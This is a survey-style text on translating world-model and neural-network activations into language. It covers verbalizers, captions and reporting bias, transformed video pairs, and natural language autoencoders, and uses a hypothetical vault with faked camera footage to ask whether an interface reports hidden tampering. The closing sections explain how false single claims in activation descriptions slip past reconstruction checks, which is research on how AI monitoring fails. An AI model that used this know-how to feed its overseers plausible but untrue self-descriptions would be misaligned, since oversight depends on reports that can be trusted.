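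The narrations are useful either way. With FOREWARN, the robot succeeded in 80 percent of trials with the cup, 70 percent with the bag and 70 percent when moving a fork into a bowl. The policy alone succeeded in 30, 20 and 10 percent. A classifier trained to recognise success directly from the predicted states did as well as FOREWARN. Wu and colleagues then changed the task descriptions, for example by adding that there was oil on the cup's handle. The classifier's success rates fell to 0, 10 and 20 percent, while FOREWARN's were 80, 70 and 60 percent. A sentence about which part of the cup the gripper holds stays true when the goal changes, so the language model can draw a new conclusion from it. Each of these figures comes from only 20 trials.

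A language model can also steer a world model instead of describing its forecasts. *WorldVLM* (Englmeier, Winter and Flohr, 2026) does this in a driving system, where a vision-language model receives the camera image and gives the world model commands.

### Questioning an image generator before it finishes

Experiments with image generators can be much larger, because a generator produces as many outcomes as the experimenter can afford. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, worked with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes a picture from a text prompt by removing noise in 28 steps. Partway through, its working state is roughly

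zₜ = (1 − σₜ)z₀ + σₜε,

where z₀ is the finished picture in compressed form, ε is pure noise, and σₜ falls from 1 to 0. At steps 6, 13 and 21, σₜ is 0.913, 0.765 and 0.465, so at step 6 the noise still has more than ten times the weight of the picture. The generator's network outputs an estimate v of ε − z₀. To get a preview, an engineer can compute zₜ − σₜv, which equals z₀ if the estimate is exact, and decode the result. At step 6 the preview is still blurred, and many details are missing.

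The team's Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) is a verbalizer, a language model trained or prompted to describe another model's activations in words. Its input is the 1,024 vectors that one layer of the generator computes, one for each patch of the picture. Each vector has 1,536 numbers, for a total of about 1.6 million. A small convolutional network compresses these to 49,152 numbers and converts the result into 64 input vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the linear adapter between BEIT and GPT-J, which could pass on everything, this network has to discard information, and what it keeps depends on the training questions.

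Yamamoto and colleagues generated 500,000 training pictures, each from its own prompt, and saved the activations at steps 6, 13 and 21. They trained a separate DAO for each step on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs, roughly five per picture. Two of the five are about details the prompt specifies, and three are about details it leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, one question is what colour the letter is, and the answer is dark green. The vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the answers from the prompts and the finished pictures. The team also had it guess the answers to the picture-specific questions without seeing the prompt or the picture, and discarded the questions it guessed correctly with enough confidence.

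The test used 1,000 new pictures, with 3,000 questions of each kind. The table shows accuracy at step 6, as judged by another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. "Shuffled" means DAO received the activations from a different picture.

| Reader and input | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| DAO, no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| DAO, shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model, decoded preview | 24.0% | 43.5% |
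| DAO, the picture's own activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

DAO also came first at steps 13 and 21, where GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. The two judges agreed on more than 90 percent of DAO's answers at step 6. On the open details, DAO scored 29 points higher with a picture's own activations than with shuffled ones, so its answers depend on the particular picture and not just the question.

DAO's lead over the vision-language model is harder to interpret, for the same reason as in FOREWARN. The vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, was not trained on these questions or on blurred previews. On the open details, it beat DAO without activations by less than 8 points, even though it was shown the preview. Training it on previews might reduce DAO's lead. When Yamamoto and colleagues gave it the prompt along with the preview, DAO still did better on the open details at every step, but this still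 compares a trained model with an untrained one.

Stable Diffusion is also easier to put into words than V-JEPA 2 or DreamerV3, because it takes text as input. Its layers repeatedly combine picture vectors with prompt vectors, so DAO can recover some of the prompt from the activations. This fits the finding that DAO's accuracy on prompt details stayed roughly level from step 6 to step 21, while its accuracy on open details tended to rise. Information also flows from the picture to the text side. In parallel work cited by Yamamoto and colleagues, Dahary and colleagues found that the generator's text-side vectors contain a lot of information about the finished picture, even at early steps.

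Details the prompt leaves open are the better test of what the generator itself has determined. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little between step 6 and step 21, but those about texture, clothing and colour improved a lot. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the generator fixes the broad composition first. As with a probe, though, a low score may only mean that DAO can't extract the information.

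A correct answer at step 6 shows that DAO can forecast the picture from the activations, but not that the generator already represents the detail asked about. If the generator adds no fresh noise after that step, its state and the prompt already determine the finished picture, and the remaining 22 steps only compute it. A capable reader might do part of that computation itself, much as LLaVA's language model filled in what CLIP's encoder had missed.

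The experiment also can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Unlike the vault's footage, a generated picture doesn't record a real scene, so the correct answer is whatever a careful onlooker would say about the finished image. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the answers in that role. DAO can often give the onlooker's answer before the picture is clear. This doesn't show whether it would report a fact that the finished picture conceals, and the training data contain no such facts.

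### Steering the generator through the verbalizer

Punzo and colleagues' caution about probes also applies to verbalizers, because DAO may decode a detail that the generator doesn't use. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training the generator to change DAO's answers. Because DAO and the generator are both neural networks, they could calculate how each generator weight affects the probability of an answer.

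For a question such as "What medium is the image made in?", they chose a desired answer a⁺, "Pencil", and an undesired one a⁻, "Photography". They then trained a small set of added weights in the generator to minimise

L = log(1 + exp(ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺))),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that DAO gives an answer. If photography leads by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and if pencil leads by 2, it is about 0.13. A second loss penalised changes in DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is.

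The training used only DAO's readings at step 6. The generator then finished its pictures, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether they had the desired attribute. The table gives the average success rate over eight attributes, including anime, sepia and rain. A method could succeed by replacing the whole scene, so each column limits the pictures' average change, measured with the visual difference metric DreamSim.

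| Method | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training, with a vision-language model reading the preview | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept Sliders, an earlier method based on pairs of prompts | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| DAO | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

These results are stronger evidence than accuracy alone. If DAO had relied on patterns that merely accompany pencil sketches, the training could have changed those patterns and raised the probability of "Pencil" without making the finished picture look like a sketch. However, with the tightest limit, DAO did worse than both other methods at producing minimal compositions. The team chose each method's strength using the same 32 prompts per attribute that it used to report the results, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

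The researchers also used DAO to find which parts of the generator produce a given attribute. They took pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red or a blue door, and estimated how much each of 1,375 components contributed to the change in DAO's answer. They then ran the generator on one prompt while replacing the outputs of the top-ranked components with their outputs from the other prompt. Replacing four components changed the attribute in 56 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent when they used the vision-language model to rank the components and 8 percent when they picked them at random. With 32 components, the figures were 86, 60 and 13 percent.

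DAO therefore reads at least some features that the generator uses to determine style, colour and similar attributes. Any single sentence it produces could still be wrong, or a guess that doesn't depend on the activations. On the open details at step 6, DAO was wrong a third of the time, and it was right more than a third of the time when given no activations.

### Building the world model in a shared image-text space

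FOREWARN and DAO each translate the states of an existing predictor. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a new world model to predict in a feature space that text already shares. The method starts from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model trained to find videos that match a piece of text. Its frozen encoder E turns a clip into features, and its frozen readout B turns features or text into vectors in a shared space.

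The team trains only a predictor P. Its input is the encoded current camera image together with a plan, which the system draws as pictures of the moving robot arm on a black background. P learns to output the features that E computes for the real clip of what happened next:

minimise ‖P(E(current image, drawn plan)) − E(real clip)‖².

Training P requires recordings of robots but no captions. The system scores each plan by the cosine similarity between B(P(…)) and B applied to the instruction and the current image, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

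Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated tabletop, where an instruction names a cube and the printed picture to put it on. The planner chose from 12 candidate movements, and the instructions and pictures were new to it. It completed 87 percent of 288 tasks. It completed 93 percent when it used the features of each plan's real outcome instead of a forecast, so forecasting lowered the success rate by only 6 points. It completed 9 percent with the drawn plans and no forecast, about what random choice would give.

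In another version, a separate world model generated a video of each outcome, and the same encoder processed it. This version completed 17 percent of the tasks. The videos looked plausible but didn't follow the planned actions, so even a perfect description of them would have been wrong about what the plan would lead to.

The world model needs no trained translator because its predictions are already in a space where the readout can compare them with text. But a shared space isn't enough. Li and colleagues repeated the test in other embedding spaces, using real outcomes. A smaller Qwen model completed 33 percent of the tasks, and Perception Encoder, which was trained by contrastive alignment like CLIP, completed none.

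The method makes translation easy by changing what the predictor learns to predict. As with the aligner to CLIP, training does not directly reward preserving a distinction that the target features lack, such as that between a diamond and a convincing fake. But an aligner leaves the distinction intact in the predictor's state, whereas P may never learn it.

Like text-to-concept, Grounded World Model scores phrases that someone supplies rather than writing sentences. It also only ranks the plans, so it will choose one even if all of them fail. These limits may be acceptable for controlling a robot. On a real arm, the system completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks, compared with 52 for a planner using a large, remotely hosted vision-language model. But like a concept bottleneck trained from scratch, Grounded World Model reveals little about what an existing predictor such as V-JEPA 2 or DreamerV3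 represents.

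## Choosing the captions and questions to train on

The caption loss doesn't reward an interface for reporting a fact that makes no difference to the captions, such as tampering that no caption mentions. The loss is lowest when, for each latent state, the system gives every caption the probability that people would write it. If people caption two states identically, a system that minimizes the loss does too, however else the states differ. Training on questions has the same limitation if none of the answers depends on the difference.

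This resembles Cai and colleagues' theorem about factors that captions omit, except that a frozen predictor still represents the omitted fact and only the interface fails to describe it.

### What people leave out

Reporting bias is the gap between what is in a scene and what people choose to mention. It also affects ordinary writing. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the phrase "people murder" is more likely than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe.

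*A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives an early measurement of how much picture captions leave out. It used 500 photos in which paid workers had labelled the visible objects in great detail. On average, a photo contained 8.04 main objects and a caption mentioned only 2.7 of them.

The omissions follow patterns. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, show a yellow scooter that people describe as yellow and a bunch of yellow bananas that they don't, because bananas are usually yellow. People also tend to leave out small objects and objects that seem unimportant to the scene. A classifier trained on such captions learns to predict what people mention, which Misra and colleagues split into two parts. For a given photo and word,

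P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) · P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) · P(absent).

Suppose the bananas are yellow with a probability of 0.99, and people mention the colour 5 percent of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. The word "yellow" then gets a probability of about 0.05, and a user could easily conclude that the classifier can't detect the colour. Misra and colleagues used only captions to train one network to estimate both whether something is present and whether people would mention it, and they report better recognition of what is in the picture.

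But captions alone do not determine the split. A product of 0.05 could also mean that the colour has a 0.05 probability of being present and that people always mention it when it is. Misra and colleagues started training by treating "mentioned" and "present" as the same, then let the network learn the difference, so the result depends partly on this starting point and on the network's design. The estimate of what is present resembles a direct translator's answer, and the estimate of what people mention resembles a human simulator's. Here too, the training data do not separate the two.

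### Why longer captions don't help

Kamath and colleagues examine four kinds of information that captions tend to omit. They explain the omissions using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which people try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

- Spatial: for a photo of two pets, people write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" gives one animal undue importance and leaves it unclear whose left is meant.
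- Counting: people write "a group of cats" instead of "six cats", because counting takes effort and the exact number rarely matters.
- Negation: nobody captions a photo of a cat and a dog with "there are no parrots", unless someone was expecting parrots.
- Temporal: if a boy is throwing a ball, people don't add that the ball will fall afterwards, because it is obvious.

The same habits would affect captions of the vault. A guard would have no reason to write the negation "Nobody has tampered with the camera" on an ordinary day.

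To estimate how often such language occurs, Kamath and colleagues searched training texts for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before", then checked samples by hand to exclude phrases like "jeans under $25". They also tested models on multiple-choice questions, on which people scored 100 percent. Each cell in the table gives the model's score, followed in brackets by the estimated share of its training texts that use this kind of language.

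| Kind | Guessing | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Molmo 7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 25.0 | 26.0 (0.1%) | 61.7 (4.7%) | 87.6 (2.2%) |
| Counting | 11.1 | 60.0 (1.7%) | 48.9 (6.0%) | 83.8 (16.8%) |
| Negation | 25.0 | 13.2 (0.1%) | 28.4 (1.4%) | 41.3 (3.2%) |
| Temporal | 50.0 | 59.0 (0.2%) | 74.5 (0.6%) | 80.5 (0.3%) |

LAION is a collection of about two billion pictures with text from the web. The word "black" occurs in 3.2 percent of its captions. Paid workers wrote the captions in COCO, of which 3.7 percent contain spatial language, 10.4 percent counting, and 0.1 percent each negation and temporal language. OpenCLIP scored below chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". Three of the four answer options negated something true of the picture, so a model that ignores "not" tends to choose one of those wrong options.

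The shares and scores are only loosely related. Molmo scored higher than LLaVA on spatial and temporal questions, although its training text contained less of both kinds of language. Molmo also trained on object coordinates, which the keyword search didn't count. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best commercial ones already did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored at least 88 percent on everything except negation, where it scored 64.7 percent.

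Kamath and colleagues also tested whether more of the same data would help, using 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion captioned pictures. Larger models and longer training improved the recognition of ordinary objects but not spatial or temporal answers, and the error rate on negation stayed at about 87 percent. Counting improved so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. These results are good evidence about image encoders trained on web captions but weaker evidence about systems with a language model, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 24 points higher on spatial questions than the 7-billion-parameter version. The developers of the best commercial models haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the models' success comes from scale or from better-chosen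 text.

Changing the annotators' instructions had a much larger effect. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under four sets of instructions. The table shows how many captions contained each kind of language.

| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's, which ask for counts and positions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
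| Those for PixMo, part of Molmo's data, which also ask for counts and positions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New ones, which ask for all four kinds | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Asking for counts and positions hardly affected temporal language, so a builder has to ask for each kind of language explicitly rather than just require longer captions. When annotators following COCO's instructions had to write at least 50 words per caption, spatial language and counting roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or temporal language.

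Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set this way. Instead, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4, compared with 50.7 after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is small, and the extra examples came from a set of counting questions, not from captions written under the new instructions.

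Better instructions also can't supply facts the annotator doesn't know. A person asked what happened before a photo was taken will make a plausible guess, and an interface trained on such guesses will learn to guess the same way. If the vault's owner asks annotators to comment on the camera in every caption, they will write that it is working normally whenever the fake footage is good enough to fool them. A human simulator will still reproduce these captions perfectly.

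### A fact that reaches the language model and goes no further

Kamath and colleagues compared training text with final scores, so their results don't show where in a system the unreported information is lost. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, traced one fact from the encoder to the answer. They used an adapter to connect a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to the language model Qwen3-1.7B, and trained both the adapter and the language model on captions and questions about videos.

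The fact tested was relative speed. Each of 540 test items shows the same clip twice, one copy above the other. Both copies have the same number of frames, but one may cover a longer stretch of the original, in which case its motion looks faster. The question is whether one copy is faster than, slower than or the same speed as the other, and guessing is right 33.3 percent of the time.

The encoder represented the clip's speed and the adapter passed it on, but the language model hardly used it. A linear probe on the frozen encoder got 86.7 percent of the items right, and a probe on the adapter's output got 83.5 percent. Inside the language model, at the position where it produces its answer, probes recovered the speed for only 47 to 54 percent of the items. The model's answer was right 33.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. In 89 percent of cases, the system gave the same answer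 for a clip and its re-timed counterpart.

This is a cleaner demonstration than Fu and colleagues' comparison of encoders with answers, because the probe and the system received the same video and the system didn't have to find marked points. But the unfamiliar format, with one clip above another, may still have confused the system. Kim and colleagues reply that adding suitable training rows also raised accuracy by 62.9 points on speed questions from TOMATO, an independent benchmark with a different format. However, the same rows added 41.9 points for a system built on the image encoder SigLIP, so part of that gain came from something other than V-JEPA's representation of speed. On TempCompass, a second benchmark, the gains were 21.8 points with V-JEPA and 0.3 with SigLIP.

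The training text did contain words for speed. In one version of the training data, which included extra questions about time but no re-timed clips, 1.6 percent of the rows used words such as "faster", "speed" or "slow motion". The system trained on about 21,000 of these rows and still scored only 36.1 percent on the test. If a single frame of a racing car makes the word "fast" likely, the interface doesn't have to measure motion to produce it. So adding the missing vocabulary may not be enough, because the right word also has to depend on the fact that the interface should report.

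### Changing the clip so that the answer changes

One way to create this dependence is to train on pairs of inputs that differ only in the detail in question. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe an early version for photos, called BiAug, in *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets*. They point out that the caption "A dog runs with a tennis ball in its mouth" fits a dog on snow as well as a dog on grass. In BiAug, a language model proposes contrasting details for an object, such as a blue boat and a red boat, and an image generator repaints the photo to match each of them, so that the two pictures require different captions.

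Kim and colleagues do this for video, without a generator. They alter the pixels or frame order of a public clip so that the right answer to a question changes. A clip of someone opening a rice cooker shows someone closing it when played backwards. Mirroring a clip turns leftward motion into rightward motion. If a program repeats a single action four times, the answer to "How many times?" is four. Their fourteen constructions cover direction, order, position in time, speed, counting, and actions that stop early or break the laws of physics. The resulting 509,000 rows made up about 6 percent of what the system was trained on, and nearly all the rest was captions and ordinary questions.

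The reason this works is easiest to see for a clip v, its reversed copy v′, and the question of whether the person is opening or closing the cooker. Write their latent states as

z(v) = c + d and z(v′) = c − d.

Here c is the average of the two states, which contains what the clips share, such as the kitchen and the cooker. The vector d is half the difference between them. Suppose that the interface computes a score g · z, where g is a list of weights and a positive score means "opening". With m = g · c and k = g · d, the scores are m + k for the original and m − k for the reversed copy. The first should be positive and the second negative, so the loss for the pair is

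L = log(1 + exp(−(k + m))) + log(1 + exp(−(k − m))).

Replacing m with −m only swaps the two terms, so the loss stays the same. The loss is also convex in m, meaning its graph curves upwards everywhere. For any fixed k it is therefore lowest at m = 0, where the shared scene contributes nothing to the answer. With k = 2, for example, the loss is 0.25 at m = 0. If the cooker itself pushes the answer towards "opening", so that m = 2, the loss rises to 0.71, because the push raises the loss on the reversed clip more than it lowers it on the original.

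Without the reversed copy, only the first term remains, and raising m from 0 to 2 lowers that term from 0.13 to 0.02. A system trained mostly on clips of people opening cookers can therefore do well by recognising the cooker and ignoring the motion.

The argument assumes that the interface can change m without changing k. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which every state is a single number, with c = 2 and d = 1. The only weight then affects both m and k, and the loss is lowest at m ≈ 0.91 instead of at zero. They therefore also measured the share of k² in k² + m² in the trained system, using the speed items, with k² and m² each averaged over the pairs. The share was 0.98 when training included the transformed clips and 0.02 when it did not.

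Most of the training rows, including all the speed rows, aren't explicitly paired. The program draws their variants so that each scene is equally likely to appear with each answer, so on average the scene doesn't help predict the answer. Explicit pairs still help. With the same number of rows, a system trained with pairs answered both versions of a speed item correctly 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for one trained without them.

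### How much depends on the encoder

With the transformed clips, the system's accuracy on the 540 speed items rose from 33.7 to 92.8 percent after 8,000 training steps. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP, which learned from captions and processes each frame separately. The table gives the accuracy of a probe on the frozen encoder and of the system's answers at the end of training, after about 27,000 steps.

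| Encoder | Transformed clips in training | Probe on encoder | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | No | 36.4% | 35.9% |
| SigLIP | Yes | 36.3% | 55.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | No | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Yes | 86.8% | 98.7% |

Reversing a clip changes the order of SigLIP's frame vectors but not the vectors themselves. A language model can work out motion by comparing frames, but it has to learn how to compare them. Reversing a clip does change V-JEPA's vectors, and changing its speed shifts them in a similar direction from one video to the next, about 50 times more consistently than in SigLIP. A few examples may be enough to teach the language model what to look for in V-JEPA's vectors.

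The final answers were more accurate than the probes for both encoders that received the transformed clips. For SigLIP the gap was 19 points, so the language model must have computed something that a linear probe couldn't read. It may have done some of this for V-JEPA too, so the 98.7 percent doesn't measure what V-JEPA represents. Removing the encoder's representation of speed gave stronger evidence that the answers use it. Kim and colleagues estimated eight directions associated with speed and deleted them from the vectors that enter the adapter's trained part. On one set of speed questions, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 65.7 percent, but deleting random directions of similar total size left it at 97.2 percent. On the 540 items the drop was smaller, from 98.7 to 91.5 percent, so the system could still recover most of those answers from what was left.

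The training generalised to new speed ratios and to clips played one after the other instead of one above the other, but not from one kind of change to another. In a control experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced all the transformed clips with a single question, whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The system answered correctly for 95.9 percent of new videos but stayed at chance on speed. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues' annotators supplied only the kinds of information that the instructions named.

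Results on natural questions were also more modest. Kim and colleagues reversed benchmark videos and checked whether the system answered correctly both before and after the reversal. A larger version with 4 billion parameters did so for 47.7 percent of the questions, which was better than comparable open systems.

The choice of text seems to matter more than the amount. Assran and colleagues trained their V-JEPA 2 system on 88.5 million samples. Kim and colleagues used 4.53 million, but their system with the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 68.2 on six video benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Assran and colleagues' system. It did worse on two of the six, including PerceptionTest, where it scored 75.0 compared with 84.0.

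### What the trainer has to know already

The method needs no new human labels because the trainer knows how each transformation affects the answer. However, a reversed clip of someone stirring soup still shows someone stirring soup, so Kim and colleagues reverse only actions with a known opposite, which they find using existing labels. Their examples about acceleration assume that the original motion was roughly steady. They checked several hundred of these examples by measuring how much the picture changed between frames, and the labels fitted 95 to 98 percent of the clips meant to speed up or slow down.

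All fourteen constructions also change something an attentive person could see. Someone who watched the reversed clip would say the cooker was closing, so a human simulator that looks closely has the same loss as a direct translator. Transformed clips can therefore correct for visible details that people don't bother to mention, but not for things people can't see.

In the vault, another transformation would be to keep the footage the same and change the actions given to the predictor. The right answer about the diamond would change if the new actions included a theft and a faked camera feed. But the trainer could label such a pair only if the actions were simple enough to understand, and the dangerous actions are the ones nobody can understand.

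### Options for a builder

A builder has five main sources of training text, not counting the methods in the next section, which don't use human text as the target.

| Source | What the interface learns to report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | Main objects and actions, and unusual features | Typical properties, minor objects, absences, exact numbers, most facts about speed |
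| Dense annotation | Topics that the instructions name | Other topics, and anything the annotators can't see |
| Generated questions | Topics that the question-writing model raises and can answer | What that model overlooks or gets wrong |
| Transformed pairs | Differences with a known effect on the answer | Facts that no available transformation changes |
| Simulator ground truth | Anything the simulator records, including hidden objects | Anything the simulator doesn't model |

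Generated questions take little effort to produce and can cover details that a caption would skip, as in the training of DAO, the verbalizer for image generators. But the models that write them learned from human text and tend to write in similar ways. GPT-4 wrote a large part of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and Kamath and colleagues found that some of the counts and positions in that text were wrong, for example "left of" where the object was on the right. An interface trained on such text may learn these errors.

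Adding the transformed clips to captions and ordinary questions did not lower the final general-knowledge scores of Kim and colleagues' system, but the system became 3 to 4 points worse at locating events in time and tracking objects.

Simulators are the only source in the table whose labels don't depend on what anyone can see or work out. Kim and colleagues used one for 66,000 of their rows, in which an object may vanish or jump to another place, and paired each impossible scene with a possible one. Those events are visible, but a simulator also records where an object is when it's hidden. A simulated vault could provide the row that human labelers get wrong, where the screen shows a perfect picture of the diamond but the label is "stolen". The human simulator would then have a higher loss than the direct translator, as long as the predictor represents the simulated theft. If it doesn't,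 the interface can only learn cues that happen to accompany thefts in the simulation. Even if the predictor does represent the theft, training might produce an interface that reports the latent state for simulated vaults and answers as a guard would for real ones.

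## Training descriptions to reconstruct the internal state

Captions, annotations and simulator labels specify what an interface should write. Another approach leaves the wording open and tests whether a description contains enough information to reconstruct the predictor's latent state. One model describes the state, a second tries to reconstruct it from the description alone, and the first is rewarded when the reconstruction is close.

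*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pair a natural language autoencoder. The team works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and built the method to describe what happens inside such models. The later tests below were also on language models. Nobody seems to have applied the method yet to a vision, video or other non-text model, so the case for using it on something like V-JEPA 2 still rests on argument.

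### How the two models train together

The system takes one activation z, the vector that a middle-to-late layer of the target model computes at one token of a text. It then prompts the verbalizer, a copy of the target model, to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the system replaces that token's vector with z multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generates a description y of fewer than 500 tokens.

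The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that z came from. It reads y, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate r(y). Both models train to minimise

L = E‖z − r(y)‖²,

where E is the average over activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer generates for them. The team first scales every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

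FVE = 1 − L / E‖z − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. In the team's open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, each is scored by the reconstructor's error, and training makes the descriptions with lower error more likely.

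L does not require readable text. A plain copy of the target model outputs nonsense at first, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. When the team skipped any preparation, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the reconstructions improved. The team therefore begins with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were after supervised training.

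### Why reconstruction could break the tie

Correct human labels can't separate the human simulator from the direct translator, but reconstruction can. Suppose that the vault predictor's state is z₁ when the diamond is safe and z₂ when a thief has faked the camera feed, that both are equally common, and that the footage is identical. A description of the footage is then the same in both cases, so the reconstructor has to return the same vector for both. Ignoring the scaling to length 1, its best choice is the midpoint, and the average loss is

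‖z₁ − z₂‖² / 4.

A description that differs between the two cases can bring this to zero, even if no labeler knows which case is which and no caption mentions tampering.

The reward for stating a fact depends on how much that fact changes the latent state. If z₁ and z₂ are 0.2 apart, the verbalizer gains only 0.01 by distinguishing them. Describing the lighting exactly may increase the reward more, if lighting takes up more of the latent state. The verbalizer has limited space, and the loss doesn't measure how much a fact matters to the vault's owner.

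A thorough description of the input could also be enough to reconstruct the latent state. The footage and the list of actions determine that state, so a reconstructor that received both in full could recompute it, including any tampering it represents, from a text that doesn't include the predictor's conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that quote the target model's input. Full copying is impossible in their system because the training texts are longer than the descriptions, and a vault's action list might also be too long to copy.

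The deeper problem is that reconstruction only requires the two descriptions to differ. "The diamond is on the pedestal this morning" and "The diamond is on the pedestal this afternoon" would be enough if the verbalizer always used the first for a real feed and the second for a faked one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general form in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still describe it wrongly.

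### Evidence from inside language models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes went beyond what a reader of the input would say. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

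This is impressive work, but part of the description may have come from the verbalizer itself. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model or a closely related model, so it could have the same tendency to guess a user's native language. Ruling that out requires baselines that withhold the activations, which the next section covers.

The reconstructor allows a more direct test. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 ends the second with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the line break already mention a rabbit. The team edited one description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. In a second experiment, the team changed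 "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

These edits show that the descriptions connect to something that affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the second result doesn't establish that the model has a belief about rewards. The added vector carries the content of the edit, and the model may respond to it much as it would to a changed instruction.

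### Picking out a state without describing it truly

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested whether the loss depends on the descriptions being true by changing the supervised training that precedes reinforcement learning. They first trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to make implausible claims, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an autoencoder with a normal start. But a language model judge rated only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal autoencoder, which was down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner avoid calling the implausible claims false, because nobody knows for certain what the model computes.

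The initial supervised training strongly affects what the descriptions claim, and for a perceptual model it would reintroduce human habits of description. If the captions used in that training never mention tampering, the verbalizer will rarely generate the word, and reinforcement learning can only reward descriptions that the verbalizer produces.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates two abilities that reconstruction scores run together. The test used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. It gave the reconstructor several accounts of the same activation and scored each account c by

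score(c) = cos(r(c), z).

The verbalizer's own description served as the true account. It competed with eight accounts of other conversations each time and won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then wrote fluent altered versions by changing one, two or four claims in the description, for example "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 56 to 64 percent of the comparisons with these versions, where guessing would win 50 percent. When a single claim was changed, it won 60.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent, which includes chance.

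On average, a false claim of this kind increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by 0.06 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and an account of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A human overseer would be worse placed to detect such a claim than the reconstructor, which trained with the verbalizer and had its output compared with the real activation.

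A private code between the two models doesn't seem to be the cause. Denamganaï found that the reconstruction usually got only a little worse when an outside model reworded the descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French.

### Confabulation

The comparison with rivals assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions contain many false claims about the input text, which they call confabulations. Claims are more often right when they concern the text's theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of confabulation stayed about the same during training, even though deleting a true claim hurts the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

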